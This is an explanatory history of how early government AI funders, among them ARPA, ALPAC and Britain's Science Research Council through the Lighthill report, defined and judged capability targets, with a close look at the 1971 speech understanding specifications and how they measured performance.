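# How early government AI research programs set and judged capability targets

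## How governments funded AI research before 1971

A capability target is a stated level of performance that a funded system must reach under set conditions and by a set date. Governments have used such targets in artificial intelligence (AI) research on and off since the early 1970s. In 1971 a study group told the US Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) what a machine for understanding speech should do by 1976, and ARPA paid several teams to build one. In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill judged AI research in a 1973 report without an agreed target to measure it against. ARPA, renamed DARPA in 1972, later set many targets at once for its Strategic Computing Initiative of 1983 to 1993. All three followed the 1960s, when governments funded AI with few stated goals and outsiders began to ask what the money had achieved.

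### Trusted laboratories and single proposals

The US Department of Defense set up ARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, to fund advanced research outside the Army, Navy and Air Force programs. AI research had little funding at the time. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth where the field took shape. A year later, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky started an AI project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on a verbal promise of a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine.

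The scale of government funding for AI research changed in 1962, when ARPA opened its Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO). The office, first led by the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider, gave broad support to a few laboratories it trusted: MIT, the Carnegie Institute of Technology, Stanford and, from 1966, the Stanford Research Institute. Licklider justified AI to the military as a key to better command and control, but the work funded on those grounds ranged from theorem proving to graphics. Project MAC, a large computing project at MIT, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. The National Research Council found that for the first 10 to 15 years, leading researchers could treat their work as essentially free of immediate applications.

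This approach to funding let researchers follow a problem wherever it led, and several laboratories grew into university departments. But it provided no agreed way to judge whether the funding had succeeded. The Stanford Research Institute did lasting work on planning and machine vision while building a robot called Shakey, but the program still drew heavy criticism when ARPA's expectations changed.

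Britain's Science Research Council, founded in 1965, was the main public funder of university science outside medicine, agriculture and the environment. Researchers proposed specific projects, committees made up largely of other scientists judged their merit, and the council paid for a fixed period. This process let the council compare individual projects, but it could not readily show whether a whole field deserved its share of funding, which is what the council asked Lighthill about AI.

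### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

American agencies had already asked that kind of question about machine translation. The Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation had supported machine translation research for about a decade, much of it on Russian scientific text. At their request, the National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) in April 1964. John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired it.

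ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) begins with two justifications for agency funding. An agency could fund research that was intellectually challenging and broadly relevant to its mission, or development that clearly promised to cut costs early, improve performance substantially or meet an operational need. The committee concluded that much of the money had been spent for the second, practical reason, so it evaluated translation as a buyer would.

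The government had little reason to be interested in buying machine translation. It had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work in ten years, while translation of every kind cost it roughly $13 million a year. Translators were not scarce. One federal service had about 4,000 under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. ALPAC defined machine translation as using an algorithm to turn machine-readable text into useful text in another language, with no human translation or editing. By that definition, there had been no machine translation of general scientific text, and ALPAC wrote that "none is in immediate prospect". In 1962, after eight years of work, a Georgetown University project tried to produce useful output but needed people to correct it. The corrected version took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human translation.

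The committee also had measurements. In one test, people reading uncorrected machine translations of physics texts were 21 percent slower than people reading human translations, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. The Air Force's machine-aided service cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, while outside contractors charged $33.

ALPAC also printed recent output from four systems beside sentences from a 1954 demonstration by Georgetown and IBM. The older sentences read better, but the 1954 team had used simple or selected text. The committee called such early results "deceptively encouraging", and funders could learn almost nothing from them about how well a system would translate ordinary documents.

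ALPAC wanted agencies to support computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science, and not to judge it by any foreseeable use in translation. It said money for translation itself should go "hardheadedly toward important, realistic, and relatively short-range goals". One of the first goals it listed was a practical method of evaluating translations.

Funders paid attention to the negative part of the ALPAC report. Church and Liberman (2021), in *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, write that machine translation became less popular after the report, especially with American funding agencies, and that the field's professional society dropped the phrase from its name in 1968. The report was probably not the only cause. Nelson (1967), covering it for *Science*, found that only a small number of American institutions had translation projects and thought enthusiasm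 had already faded.

ALPAC's case was strong on cost and quality, but the committee judged machine translation by its own standard. It reconstructed the field's goal after the fact as producing English text ultimately indistinguishable from an American scientist's, and it expected the systems to be useful without human help. A sponsor who had asked for rough output, good enough to show an analyst which papers deserved a proper translation, might have judged them less harshly, since ALPAC itself found most of the raw output decipherable.

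### The Mansfield Amendment

In November 1969, Section 203 of U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-121* (1969) barred the Department of Defense from using that year's funds for any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The clause became known as the Mansfield Amendment, after Senate majority leader Mike Mansfield, although The Harvard Crimson's *Bill in Congress Could Cut Back Research Grants* (1969) credits it to Senator Fulbright. According to Physics Today, campus researchers also worried that if they now defended their work as militarily relevant, they might have to defend it again to militant students who had been told it was pure science.

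Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), checked the results in June 1970. GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act Requiring Relationship of Research* reports that every office interpreted the rule differently and that nobody had defined its phrase "direct and apparent". In the Navy's general physics program, the first two levels of review rejected five of 200 projects, but the final number rejected was 47. Army headquarters reinstated 14 of 28 projects that a field office had rejected. Officials told the auditors that nearly any project could pass if it was described with the proper phrases.

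The three services disqualified 434 of about 6,600 projects. Of these, 220 drew on that year's money and accounted for $8.8 million, about 2 percent of the basic research budget, though many would have kept receiving funds for years. ARPA disqualified no projects and asked only that each have at least one military application. GAO thought several of ARPA's choices were doubtful, including a $9.6 million effort to build computer tools for behavioral scientists.

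On paper, section 203 did no direct damage to ARPA. The agency's director told a House committee that it had begun steering its projects toward military ends in late 1967, before the law existed. The law did add a requirement that every project, down to the working level, have a written statement of its purpose. These statements named a use but no level of performance, so a project could satisfy the requirement without ever producing anything that worked. Still, the requirement favored research whose purpose a manager could easily explain to a layman, such as work on a machine that obeys spoken orders.

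### Pierce's letter and the speech recognizers of 1970

Pierce also criticized speech recognition research in a 1969 letter, "Whither Speech Recognition?", in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. In the abstract, reproduced in slides from the IEEE (2021), he acknowledged that the subject had glamor and had attracted funds, but called the results "less glamorous". General-purpose recognition seemed far away to him, and special-purpose recognition seemed severely limited.

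Pierce's scientific argument was that a machine could not transcribe general speech without a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language, because much of what a listener seems to hear comes from memory. Furui (2015), in *Whither Speech Recognition*, a Japanese retrospective on Pierce's letter, summarizes the argument with the example of a noisy train. Native speakers of English can follow a conversation there that a fluent foreigner cannot, because they constantly guess what comes next.

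Pierce also criticized how researchers in the field worked. He compared the field's appeal to funders with that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and complained that researchers spent a great deal on elaborate systems but did not do experiments and gained no simple, certain knowledge. He wanted them to ask themselves why they were working in the field and what they could expect to accomplish. Furui writes that Bell Laboratories stopped its own speech recognition research and resumed it only several years later.

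Some of the criticism of speech recognition research was deserved. In 1960, Licklider expected significant speech recognition by 1965, according to Communications of the ACM. Science News called one IBM device promising in 1967, when it could recognize the words "one" through "nine". Most recognizers of the period handled isolated words, so the speaker had to pause after each one. They chose from a short list of words that the same speaker had read to them beforehand.

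*Aspects of Speech Recognition by Computer* (Vicens, 1969), a Stanford thesis that ARPA funded, shows roughly where the limits of speech recognition lay. Vicens's program identified 97 percent of a list of 70 French words from a single speaker, taking two to three seconds a word. The time rose to 16 to 17 seconds per item with a list of 561 English words and short phrases. On a list of 54 words, going from one speaker to ten raised the time from two or three seconds a word to between nine and twelve. None of these lists came close to ordinary conversation.

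Pierce could reply that results like these had no economically sound use. But his argument about guessing was weaker against a machine with a narrow job. If a computer takes only a few kinds of command, its program can also guess, because programmers can specify in advance which words make sense.

### Connected speech, grammar and branching factor

In connected speech, words mostly run together without pauses. Vicens tried defining a syllable by sound alone, as a stretch between two silences or between a silence and a hissing consonant. By that definition, "how are you" was one word of one syllable. A program for connected speech therefore has to find where each word begins and ends while it identifies the words, and a mistake about one word can cause a mistake about the next.

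A program's vocabulary and grammar limit which strings of words are possible. The vocabulary is the list of words the program knows. The grammar, as these researchers used the term, is a set of rules for which words may follow which. For example, a robot arm might accept only commands made of "take" or "drop", then "the", then "red", "blue" or "green", then "block" or "ball". The vocabulary has eight words, so if any word could stand in any of the four places, there would be 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 possible strings. The grammar allows only 2 × 1 × 3 × 2 = 12.

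The branching factor is the average number of words that the grammar allows at each point in a sentence. Here it is (2 + 1 + 3 + 2) ÷ 4 = 2, so the program typically has to distinguish between two words instead of eight. Vicens used a grammar this way to rule out words that could not come next. One application was a robot arm at Stanford that worked with a television camera and took spoken commands.

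Vocabulary size alone is therefore a poor measure of how hard a task is. A program with 1,000 words whose grammar allows ten of them at each point has the same branching factor as one that recognizes the ten digits in any order. The branching factor is also incomplete, because it ignores how similar the words sound. If the robot's three colors were replaced by the names Ben, Ken and Len, the branching factor would still be 2, but the task would be much harder.

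Computing power was the other constraint. Engineers rated a computer's speed in MIPS, millions of instructions executed per second. If a program needs 30 million instructions to process a three-second sentence, a 1 MIPS computer takes 30 seconds, or ten times real time, and a 10 MIPS computer takes three seconds, the length of the sentence. The rating is rough, since one machine's instruction may do more work than another's. Vicens reported 10 to 15 seconds for grammatical sentences of three to four seconds, around three or four times real time. A sponsor planning five years ahead had to decide how much of the remaining gap to close with better programs and how much to leave to faster computers.

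### The parts of a capability target

A complete target has seven parts. The robot arm can serve again, with invented figures.

| Part | What it fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | What the system must do | Carry out spoken commands to a robot arm |
| Conditions | The circumstances in which it must do it | Connected speech, the eight-word grammar, ten speakers new to the program, a quiet room |
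| Measure | What the testers count | Commands on which the arm does the wrong thing |
| Threshold | How good is good enough | Fewer than 5 in 100 |
| Date | When the test takes place | Three years after the first payment |
| Resources | The money and computing power allowed | A fixed budget, a 1 MIPS computer, at most five times real time |
| Judge | Who runs the test and rules on the result | A team that did not build the system, using recordings the builders have not heard |

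The parts of a target depend on one another. A threshold of 5 errors in 100 is harder to meet if the grammar allows fifty words at each point than if it allows two. The measure matters as much. If a program misrecognizes "the", testers who count word errors will record one, but testers who count only what the arm does will not. If the target sets no limit on resources, a team can meet the threshold on a machine too slow or expensive for anyone to use. And if the sponsor doesn't name a judge, the builders may grade their own work, or a committee may choose the threshold itself years later, as ALPAC did.

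## The 1971 target for speech understanding

Unlike the American agencies that had funded machine translation, ARPA asked a study group of nine researchers whether a useful speech system was feasible and what it should be able to do before it paid for a large program. Allen Newell, a pioneer of AI research at Carnegie-Mellon University, chaired the group. Licklider, who had opened ARPA's computing office nine years earlier, was a member.

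ARPA wanted to know whether anyone could demonstrate a useful recognizer with "greater power than current isolated word recognition programs", according to the group's report, as quoted in KubeDojo's online history *The DARPA SUR Program*. The group named Vicens's program as one of two examples of what already existed. Lawrence Roberts, then head of ARPA's computing office, gave the members their first instructions in Pittsburgh. *Natural Communication with Computers* (Woods, Bates and colleagues, 1974) reports that he played down any immediate need for real-time operation.

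Carnegie-Mellon published the group's report in May 1971. A commercial publisher reprinted it two years later as *Speech understanding systems* (Newell, Barnett, Forgie and the group's six other members, 1973). The group's charge used the word "recognition", but the members wrote about "understanding", and much of their target followed from that choice.

### The initial and final specifications

The group started from initial specifications for a machine that would handle 10,000 words over the telephone by 1973. Turn (1974), in *The Use of Speech for Man-Computer Communication*, a RAND Corporation study for the agency, explains that the telephone was attractive because any ordinary telephone could serve as a complete computer terminal and the network to carry the speech already existed. Speech was also faster than typing. People read ordinary prose aloud at about four words a second, while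 a skilled typist managed about two.

The members concluded that nobody could build such a machine in time, and they recommended an easier one for a later date. They called the description of this easier machine the final specifications. Three of the changes from the original target were large.

| Term | Initial specifications | Final specifications | What the change made easier |
|---|---|---|---|
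| Vocabulary | 10,000 words | 1,000 words, slightly selected | The program stores a tenth as many words, and fewer of them sound alike |
| Sound | Telephone speech | A good microphone in a quiet room | The signal reaches the program with less noise and distortion |
| Demonstration | 1973 | 1976 | Teams can build one system, learn from its mistakes and build another |

KubeDojo lists the rest of the final specifications. The system would accept continuous speech from many cooperative speakers of the General American dialect. Its builders could tune it slightly to each speaker, and speakers would have to adapt only in natural ways. Its grammar could be "highly artificial", and its task would be fairly simple. It would keep a simple psychological model of the user, interact gracefully, misunderstand less than 10 percent of sentences and answer in a few times real time.

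The group considered several tasks. In a data management task, the user asks for facts from a stored file. In a computer status task, the user asks how a computer is running. The group accepted either of these or a similar task, but ruled out a computer consultant, which would advise people on using a computer. People who consult an expert often cannot say exactly what is wrong, so the program would have to work out what they knew and were trying to do. Answering questions about a stored file takes much less guesswork because the programmers already know what the file contains.

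### Why the group asked for five years

The report concluded that three years would not be enough to meet the initial specifications, and that five years gave "a reasonable chance of success" with the final ones. Because the group changed both the date and the difficulty, these conclusions don't show how much each change mattered. The members could have believed that the 10,000-word telephone system needed six years or twenty.

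The state of the field in 1971 supports their caution. *Military Applications of Speech Understanding Systems* (Turn, Hoffman and Lippiatt, 1974), another RAND study for the agency, collected results from recent laboratory systems. A 1971 IBM system handled continuous speech from several speakers with a 250-word vocabulary and recognized 75 percent correctly. The final specifications called for a vocabulary four times as large. Most of the other systems handled isolated words or the ten digits.

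Inexperience was a further reason to allow more time. Raj Reddy, who led the speech work at Carnegie-Mellon and sat on the study group, later recalled in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* that researchers had almost no experience with connected speech when the program began. A designer faced 10 to 15 major decisions, such as how to cut up the signal and how to search for the best sentence, with three to ten plausible options for each. Reddy put the number of possible designs at between one million and 100 million. The choices also affected one another, so a team could not judge one properly without a complete system.

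The committee that supervised the program told each team to finish a complete but preliminary system within two years. Woods and colleagues explain that these early systems were meant to prove the teams' competence and let the final ones benefit from a first round of mistakes. The schedule therefore had to run past 1973 to leave time for the final systems.

The group also stated its doubts in the final specifications, which end with a system demonstrable in 1976 "with a moderate chance of success". ALPAC had criticized machine translation for failing at a goal that the committee itself reconstructed afterwards, whereas ARPA had a written warning in 1971 that a competent team might fail. But "moderate" could mean one chance in three or three in four, a difference that would have mattered to a sponsor deciding whether to fund the work.

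### The nineteen dimensions

The group broke the problem into nineteen dimensions, each of which a designer could make easier or harder. Turn and colleagues went through each dimension to see what a military user would need. Their comments show what the group kept and what it gave up in the final specifications.

On the first dimension, the kind of speech, the group made no concessions and required continuous speech. Isolated-word systems made speakers pause for a tenth to a quarter of a second between words, which slowed them down and probably tired them. Allowing continuous speech shifted that burden to the program.

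The group specified both the number of speakers and their dialect. A system for many people must either work for any voice or store a profile of each one. The group asked for cooperative speakers of General American, so the programs did not have to handle strong regional or foreign accents, or people who mumble or try to trick the machine. Turn and colleagues doubted that the armed forces could keep such a restriction for long, since they were recruiting more women and more people from ethnic minorities and might work with allied troops.

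The target allowed two separate concessions, a quiet room and a good microphone. The quiet room excluded noise from aircraft, vehicles and other people's conversations. The good microphone excluded the distortion and electrical noise of a telephone line, which made the task considerably easier. Reddy reports that in later Carnegie-Mellon tests with spoken digits, telephone input raised the error rate to as high as 11 percent.

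The next two dimensions are system tuning and user training. In system tuning, a new user reads some or all of the vocabulary to the machine so that it can store their pronunciation. In user training, the user learns to adapt to the machine. Newell's group pointed out that people easily pick up new words and rules of grammar but cannot easily change how they pronounce the sounds of their own language. This helps explain the compromise in the final specifications, in which speakers could learn an artificial grammar while the machine did most of the adapting to their voices.

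Four dimensions cover language: vocabulary, grammar, meaning and the model of the user. Limiting the vocabulary to 1,000 words reduced storage and confusion between words. The vocabulary could also be "slightly selected", which let builders replace a few troublesome words. If a program had difficulty with "p", "t" and "k" at the start of words, for instance, its builders could choose synonyms that began with other sounds. An artificial grammar reduced the number of words the program had to consider at each point. Military reports of hostile aircraft already followed a similar rule, as they had to state what, where, where to and when, in that order.

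Knowledge of meaning helps where grammar fails, such as in telling apart two words that sound the same. A narrow task limits how much of this knowledge the programmers must supply. A model of the user adds information about one person's habits and experience. Turn and colleagues said that building such models was difficult and poorly understood. The group asked only for a simple one.

Newell's group thought that an application's success depended mainly on how skillfully the system dealt with its users, for example when it asked someone to rephrase a request. Yet the final specifications required only that interaction be "graceful", and two reasonable judges could disagree about whether a system met that standard. For reliability, the specifications set an error limit of 10 percent. The response time target, "a few times real time", allowed the program to finish processing a three-second sentence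 some seconds after the speaker finished.

Processing power, memory, system organization and cost describe the machine. The group assumed a processor of 100 MIPS, far faster than the computers the teams would use. The smaller vocabulary also reduced the memory needed. Turn and colleagues wrote that accurate recognition often took 2,000 bits of storage per word for each speaker. At that rate, a vocabulary of 1,000 words needs 2 million bits per speaker, compared with 20 million for 10,000 words. System organization is how designers divide the work among programs and processors. Cost was the hardest item to judge in advance, and three years into the program the RAND researchers still had almost no information about it.

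The last dimension is when the system would be available. The 1976 date was for a laboratory research prototype. Military systems typically took about six years to go from concept to use, and Turn and colleagues expected no operational speech understanding system before 1980.

### Errors of meaning

The 10 percent limit applied to semantic errors, sentences that the system misunderstands so that it would act wrongly. Counting wrong words would have been simpler, but the group chose semantic errors because of what the machine was for. *Speech Understanding Research* (Walker, 1973), the first annual report from the Stanford Research Institute's team, distinguishes speech recognition from speech understanding. Recognition aimed at a written transcript of the sounds and words, while understanding aimed at the message the speaker intended, in relation to some task, despite mistakes in speaking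 and hearing.

Walker's team used a simulated table with a white box, five colored blocks and three pyramids. In one demonstration, the spoken command was "Put the black block in the box". The program predicted which words could come next and compared them with the recorded sound. The researchers had not yet written the routines to check "put", "the" and "in", so they typed in those words, and the program had to find only "black", "block" and "box" in the recording.

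The program nearly failed on the last word, "box". It looked first for an adjective, and the sound matched "black" at the third of four confidence levels. A program that relied on sound alone could have stopped there. But the recording ended at that word, and a command about blocks can't end with "in the black", so the program went back, tried nouns, and matched "box" at the highest level. The simulated arm then moved the block.

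Counting word errors can be misleading. Suppose the table is the same and the program hears "Put a black block in the box", with one word wrong. The table has only one black block, so the arm still does what the speaker wanted. The testers would record a word error but no semantic error.

Suppose the command is "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box", and the program recognizes all ten words. The speaker may want the pyramid placed on a block that is already in the box, but the program could instead look for a pyramid standing on a block and put that pyramid in the box. The testers would record this wrong action as a semantic error.

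Counting only errors of meaning also made the threshold easier to reach. A program that gets each word right 97 percent of the time, with errors independent from word to word, would recognize all seven words of Walker's command in 0.97⁷, or about 81 percent, of attempts. If the group had required perfect transcripts of 90 percent of such sentences, the program would have needed about 98.5 percent accuracy on each word to pass. But if half of the flawed sentences still led to the right action, the semantic error rate would be just under 10 percent, and the program would meet the target.

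This leniency was reasonable for a machine that answers questions. *Implications of an Early Experiment in Speech Understanding*, a 1989 Bell Laboratories paper, made the same distinction between transcription and understanding. It defined understanding as turning speech into the appropriate action, such as a correct answer, and argued that most uses of pure transcription were rather artificial. Pierce, also at Bell Laboratories, had made a similar point twenty years earlier.

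The measure has weaknesses, though. Few mistakes in numbers are harmless, and Turn and colleagues noted that a system must get certain numerical information exactly right whatever the measure. The rate also depends on the task. If a machine can take only a few actions, a badly garbled sentence may still lead to the right action, so 10 percent is easier to reach on some tasks than on others.

The 10 percent error threshold suited a laboratory demonstration much better than a cockpit. At that rate, a person who gives ten commands has a 65 percent chance that at least one will go wrong. Military users could limit the damage, for example with a "stand by" command that the listener repeats before anyone says "execute", but the rate was still high for anyone who depended on the machine.

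### How tightly the grammar could restrict the speaker

The final specifications have most of the parts of a complete target: a task, conditions, a measure, a threshold, a date and an allowance of computing power. But the group allowed a highly artificial grammar and set no minimum branching factor, so the specifications do not limit how restrictive the grammar could be.

This omission mattered more than any of the vague adjectives. A system with a 1,000-word vocabulary and a grammar that allows ten words at each point has ten million possible seven-word sentences. With the same vocabulary but a hundred words allowed at each point, there are a hundred trillion. Both systems meet the vocabulary requirement, although the second has ten million times as many sentences to tell apart.

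Woods and colleagues, at the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), wrote that the program's mandate permitted "very tightly constrained syntax and semantics" to make up for uncertainty about the sounds. The BBN team chose not to take full advantage of this, because such limits would also restrict what people could do with the systems. It aimed for fairly fluent English and a broad range of meanings. It expected the program's main product to be knowledge of how performance changes with vocabulary, grammar, range of meaning and the quality of the acoustic analysis.

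BBN had some evidence that knowledge of language could make up for mistakes in identifying speech sounds. At the start of its project, Dennis Klatt and Kenneth Stevens of MIT tried to read sentences from spectrograms, which are pictures of sound. In the first phase, they looked through a narrow slot that showed about three speech sounds at a time and tried not to guess the words. They got 25 to 30 percent of the sounds wrong, even though they were allowed to give vague answers. In the second phase, they could use a computerized dictionary and everything they knew about English, and they identified 96 percent of the words.

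The experiment supports the group's decision to let programs use grammar and meaning. It is much weaker evidence about artificial grammars, because the two men were expert readers and could use their full knowledge of English. A machine with a very restrictive grammar might get its words right just because it has hardly any alternatives to choose from.

Under these specifications, a team could improve its chances by tightening its grammar, while a more natural grammar made the test harder without lowering the pass mark. Researchers already knew that a grammar reduces the choice of next words, so the group could have prevented this by requiring an average of, say, at least 30 possible next words at each point. Even an imperfect measure like that would have revealed the largest difference between tasks.

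In a 1983 paper on speech recognition, IBM researchers called vocabulary size by itself "practically useless as a measure of difficulty" (quoted in KubeDojo) and used perplexity instead. Perplexity expresses how uncertain the next word is as a number of equally likely choices. One of IBM's test languages had several hundred words but a perplexity of only 7.27, so predicting the next word was about as hard as choosing among seven equally likely words. Klatt, a member of the study group, also criticized the specifications after the program ended.

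The less precise terms were also open to interpretation. "Many" speakers could mean five or fifty. "Slight" tuning had no upper limit, and later accounts differ on whether the 20 to 30 sentences per speaker that Carnegie-Mellon's HARPY system needed counted as slight. The list also did not specify the number of test sentences or who would judge the results. In a test of 20 sentences, one mistake changes the error rate by five percentage points, so luck could decide whether a system passed.

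### Public data and instrumented systems

The study group saw that a threshold alone would not let outsiders compare systems. In the results that Turn and colleagues collected, Texas Instruments reported 99 percent correct recognition of ten digits in continuous speech. BBN reported 91 to 94 percent for 109 isolated words, with each system trained to a single speaker. IBM reported 75 percent for 250 words of continuous speech. Nobody could tell from these figures which laboratory had the best methods, because the vocabularies, speakers and kinds of speech all differed.

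The group proposed that researchers prepare good, suitably varied speech recordings and make them public, so that everyone could see how different programs handled the same material. Without such data, the members wrote, "it will never be possible to understand the claims or their basis". They added that the main purpose was to learn from success and failure, and that assigning credit mattered less.

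The group also wanted clear task descriptions and instrumented systems. An instrumented system records what happens at each stage as well as the final answer. If a program outputs "blue" when the speaker said "black", the record should show whether the acoustic analysis misidentified the vowel, the dictionary had a poor pronunciation of "black", or a later stage rejected the right word. The group wanted teams to run complete systems as a baseline, because a component that performs well alone may work badly with the others.

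Pierce had complained that elaborate systems taught researchers little. These proposals answered him more directly than the performance figures did, because shared recordings and a log of each stage would let researchers learn even from a failed system. The group also said that success needed several technical communities and "some form of cooperative and evaluative endeavor", so it expected rival teams to help one another while ARPA compared them.

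Data sharing was recommended, but the specifications did not require it, and they called only for "a task like" data management or computer status. The teams chose different tasks. Walker started with toy blocks. BBN started with questions about lunar rocks and moved to managing a travel budget. Carnegie-Mellon's first system played chess, among other things, and its later ones retrieved documents. KubeDojo describes the program as submitting rival designs to the same task. That is a fair account of what the group wanted, but not of how the teams worked in these years. Each team had its own vocabulary and grammar, so even shared recordings would have been of limited use to the others.

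### The members and the contracts

Several people who wrote the target later worked to meet it. ARPA chose five teams to build complete systems: Carnegie-Mellon, BBN, the System Development Corporation, the Stanford Research Institute and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Newell and Reddy were at Carnegie-Mellon, and Reddy became the principal investigator on its contracts. William Woods led BBN's project, and James Forgie described Lincoln Laboratory's system in 1974. At least four of the nine members came from laboratories funded to build systems. Klatt, at MIT, helped with BBN's first experiments.

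ARPA was also choosing among groups it already funded. BBN's speech project grew out of ARPA-funded language research that began in October 1970, seven months before the study group reported. The System Development Corporation was also an ARPA contractor, and its *Computer-Assisted Planning* (1971) covers work for the agency from March to September 1971. This resembled the old practice of supporting a few trusted laboratories, except that there was now a written target.

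The obvious danger of this arrangement was that future contractors had a reason to ask for more time and an easier test. The group cut the vocabulary by nine-tenths, dropped the requirement to handle telephone speech and added three years. It also let the builders decide how difficult the grammar would be. Pierce, the best-known skeptic, was not a member, and no member was responsible for buying or using the finished machine. A prospective user might have accepted a smaller vocabulary in exchange for telephone speech, or asked for a much lower error rate.

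However, outsiders in 1971 would have had trouble writing a sensible target. The few people who had built a program for connected speech worked in the laboratories that could use the money. The nineteen dimensions reflect their knowledge, and a committee of users would probably have missed most of them. The researchers also chose a target beyond what they could already do, since the best comparable result in the RAND collection was 75 percent recognition with a vocabulary a quarter the size. Reddy had every reason to call the proposal highly ambitious, but that figure supports him.

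BBN's choice of a harder grammar is also evidence that the members did not simply write themselves an easy test. The more serious problem was that the rules allowed a contractor to choose an easy test. ARPA could have kept the same experts and reduced this risk by asking someone outside the teams to choose the grammar and test sentences once the designs were ready.

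## The Lighthill report of 1973

ARPA let speech researchers help write the target they would later have to meet. Britain's Science Research Council instead asked an outsider, James Lighthill, to judge the whole field of AI, though nobody had agreed beforehand what the field should have achieved. Lighthill was Lucasian Professor of Mathematics at Cambridge and a well-known specialist in fluid dynamics.

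### Why the council asked an outsider

The council's official reason for the survey was that it was receiving more applications for AI research. These involved engineering, mathematics and biology, so they concerned several of its boards and committees, and the council wanted a general view. Its chairman, Brian Flowers, chose Lighthill because he had research experience across disciplines but did not work in AI. The council published his survey and four replies early in 1973 in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

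There were also problems at the University of Edinburgh, which had Britain's oldest AI group. The group was pressing for an American computer, the DEC System 10, which most American AI researchers used. Its senior staff were also quarreling. Howe (2007), a later head of the department, explains in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* that Donald Michie wanted to work out how to build intelligent robots, while Richard Gregory and Christopher Longuet-Higgins wanted to use computers to understand the mind. Gregory left in 1970. According to Howe, the council invited Lighthill because it had heard about the discord.

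The council also let Lighthill know roughly what it expected. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020), a history based on Lighthill's papers, finds that the council gave this apparently independent report a preliminary steer. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls it "quite a strong steer". Agar also argues that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems. The council could therefore probably have guessed which parts of AI he would like.

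Lighthill called his report a highly personal view, showing how AI looked to a lay person after two months of reading, conversation and letters. Agar found in the archives that Lighthill's expenses came to £491.40 for 39 working days. Lighthill thanked about fifty people, but Michie complained that leading Americans such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky were on the list only because Lighthill had read their work. Michie also implied that Lighthill had visited Edinburgh without asking to see its experimental robot.

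The survey made no costed recommendations, and the published version left out all of Lighthill's specific comments on British research. British researchers therefore had to respond to a judgment of AI worldwide that did not cover their projects.

### Categories A, B and C

Lighthill sorted AI research by its long-term purpose.

| Category | Purpose | Examples | Lighthill's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
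| A, advanced automation | To replace people at particular tasks | Reading print, recognizing speech, translation, factory assembly, proving theorems | Some respectable results, but fewer than researchers had hoped for |
| B, building robots | To mimic human abilities and so form a bridge between A and C | Machines that coordinate eye and hand, chess programs, conversation about toy blocks | Slower and more discouraging progress, with little benefit to A or C |
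| C, computer-based study of the central nervous system | To build models that scientists can compare with data on brains and behavior | Models of the cerebellum, memory, vision and language | Some respectable results, mostly of use to psychology |

Lighthill used "robot" to mean any automatic device, with or without a body, that mimicked human functions but was not meant to replace people in useful work. A chess program was therefore a robot, while a factory assembly machine belonged in category A.

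Category A had practical aims and close ties to control engineering and general computing, while category C had scientific aims and close ties to psychology and neurobiology. Lighthill wrote that if AI consisted only of these two, the council could support them separately. AI was a single field only if category B joined them, and he thought B was justified mainly by what it could contribute to the other two. He found that it had contributed little, so he concluded that it had failed as a bridge between them. He predicted that AI would break up over the next 25 years as each useful part moved closer to its own application.

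Lighthill judged category A by comparing it with what industry had achieved by conventional methods. One British company had used classical control technology to build an automatic landing system for aircraft, and regulators had certified it after demanding a failure rate below one in ten million. AI had nothing similar. Lighthill cited the ALPAC report on machine translation and wrote that large spending on machine recognition of ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted". His best example of success was DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of chemical compounds from measurements of their mass. He said it worked because its designers had put so much detailed chemistry into it.

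McCarthy's 1974 article, *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, showed that the comparison with aircraft was weaker than it looked, because the landing system relied on radio signals and a straight runway guaranteed to be clear. He argued that nobody would use AI for that, but that a system would need AI if it had to find a dirt strip by sight, tell it apart from a road and avoid the cows. He admitted that the techniques were not nearly ready for problems that difficult.

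In category B, Lighthill reported that robots needed a great deal of computer time just to distinguish everyday objects of very different shapes. After 25 years, chess programs had reached only the level of a good club player. He made a partial exception for Terry Winograd's program at MIT, which conversed in ordinary English about blocks on a simulated table. Lighthill admired it, but thought its main value was to the study of human language, in category C. Even this tiny world required a large computer and very sophisticated programming, and the conversation was slow.

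### Combinatorial explosion

Lighthill singled out one general cause for the disappointments, which he called the combinatorial explosion. As a problem gets larger, the number of possibilities a program must search grows so fast that faster computers barely help.

Suppose a program has to find which three facts in its memory together solve a problem. With 100 facts, it has 161,700 sets of three to check. With 1,000 facts, it has about 166 million, roughly a thousand times as many.

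The number of possible action sequences grows even faster. A program that can choose among *n* actions at each of *r* steps has *n*ʳ possible sequences. With ten actions, six steps give a million sequences and twelve give a trillion. A computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further ahead in the same time, because 10³ = 1,000.

Lighthill's clearest example of the combinatorial explosion was theorem proving. In the 1950s and early 1960s, researchers hoped that computers could prove theorems using general procedures from mathematical logic. The explosion canceled out most of what they gained from faster machines, so they turned to heuristics, rules of thumb that cut down the search. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who wrote one of the replies to Lighthill, gave the example of traveling from Cambridge to Edinburgh by going to London first. The rule isn't always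 best, but it saves looking at every road and railway in Britain.

Heuristics can greatly reduce a search, but the number of possible sequences still grows exponentially with the number of steps. If a rule cuts the choices at each step from ten to three, a ten-step search falls from ten billion sequences to 59,049, but a twenty-step search still has about 3.5 billion.

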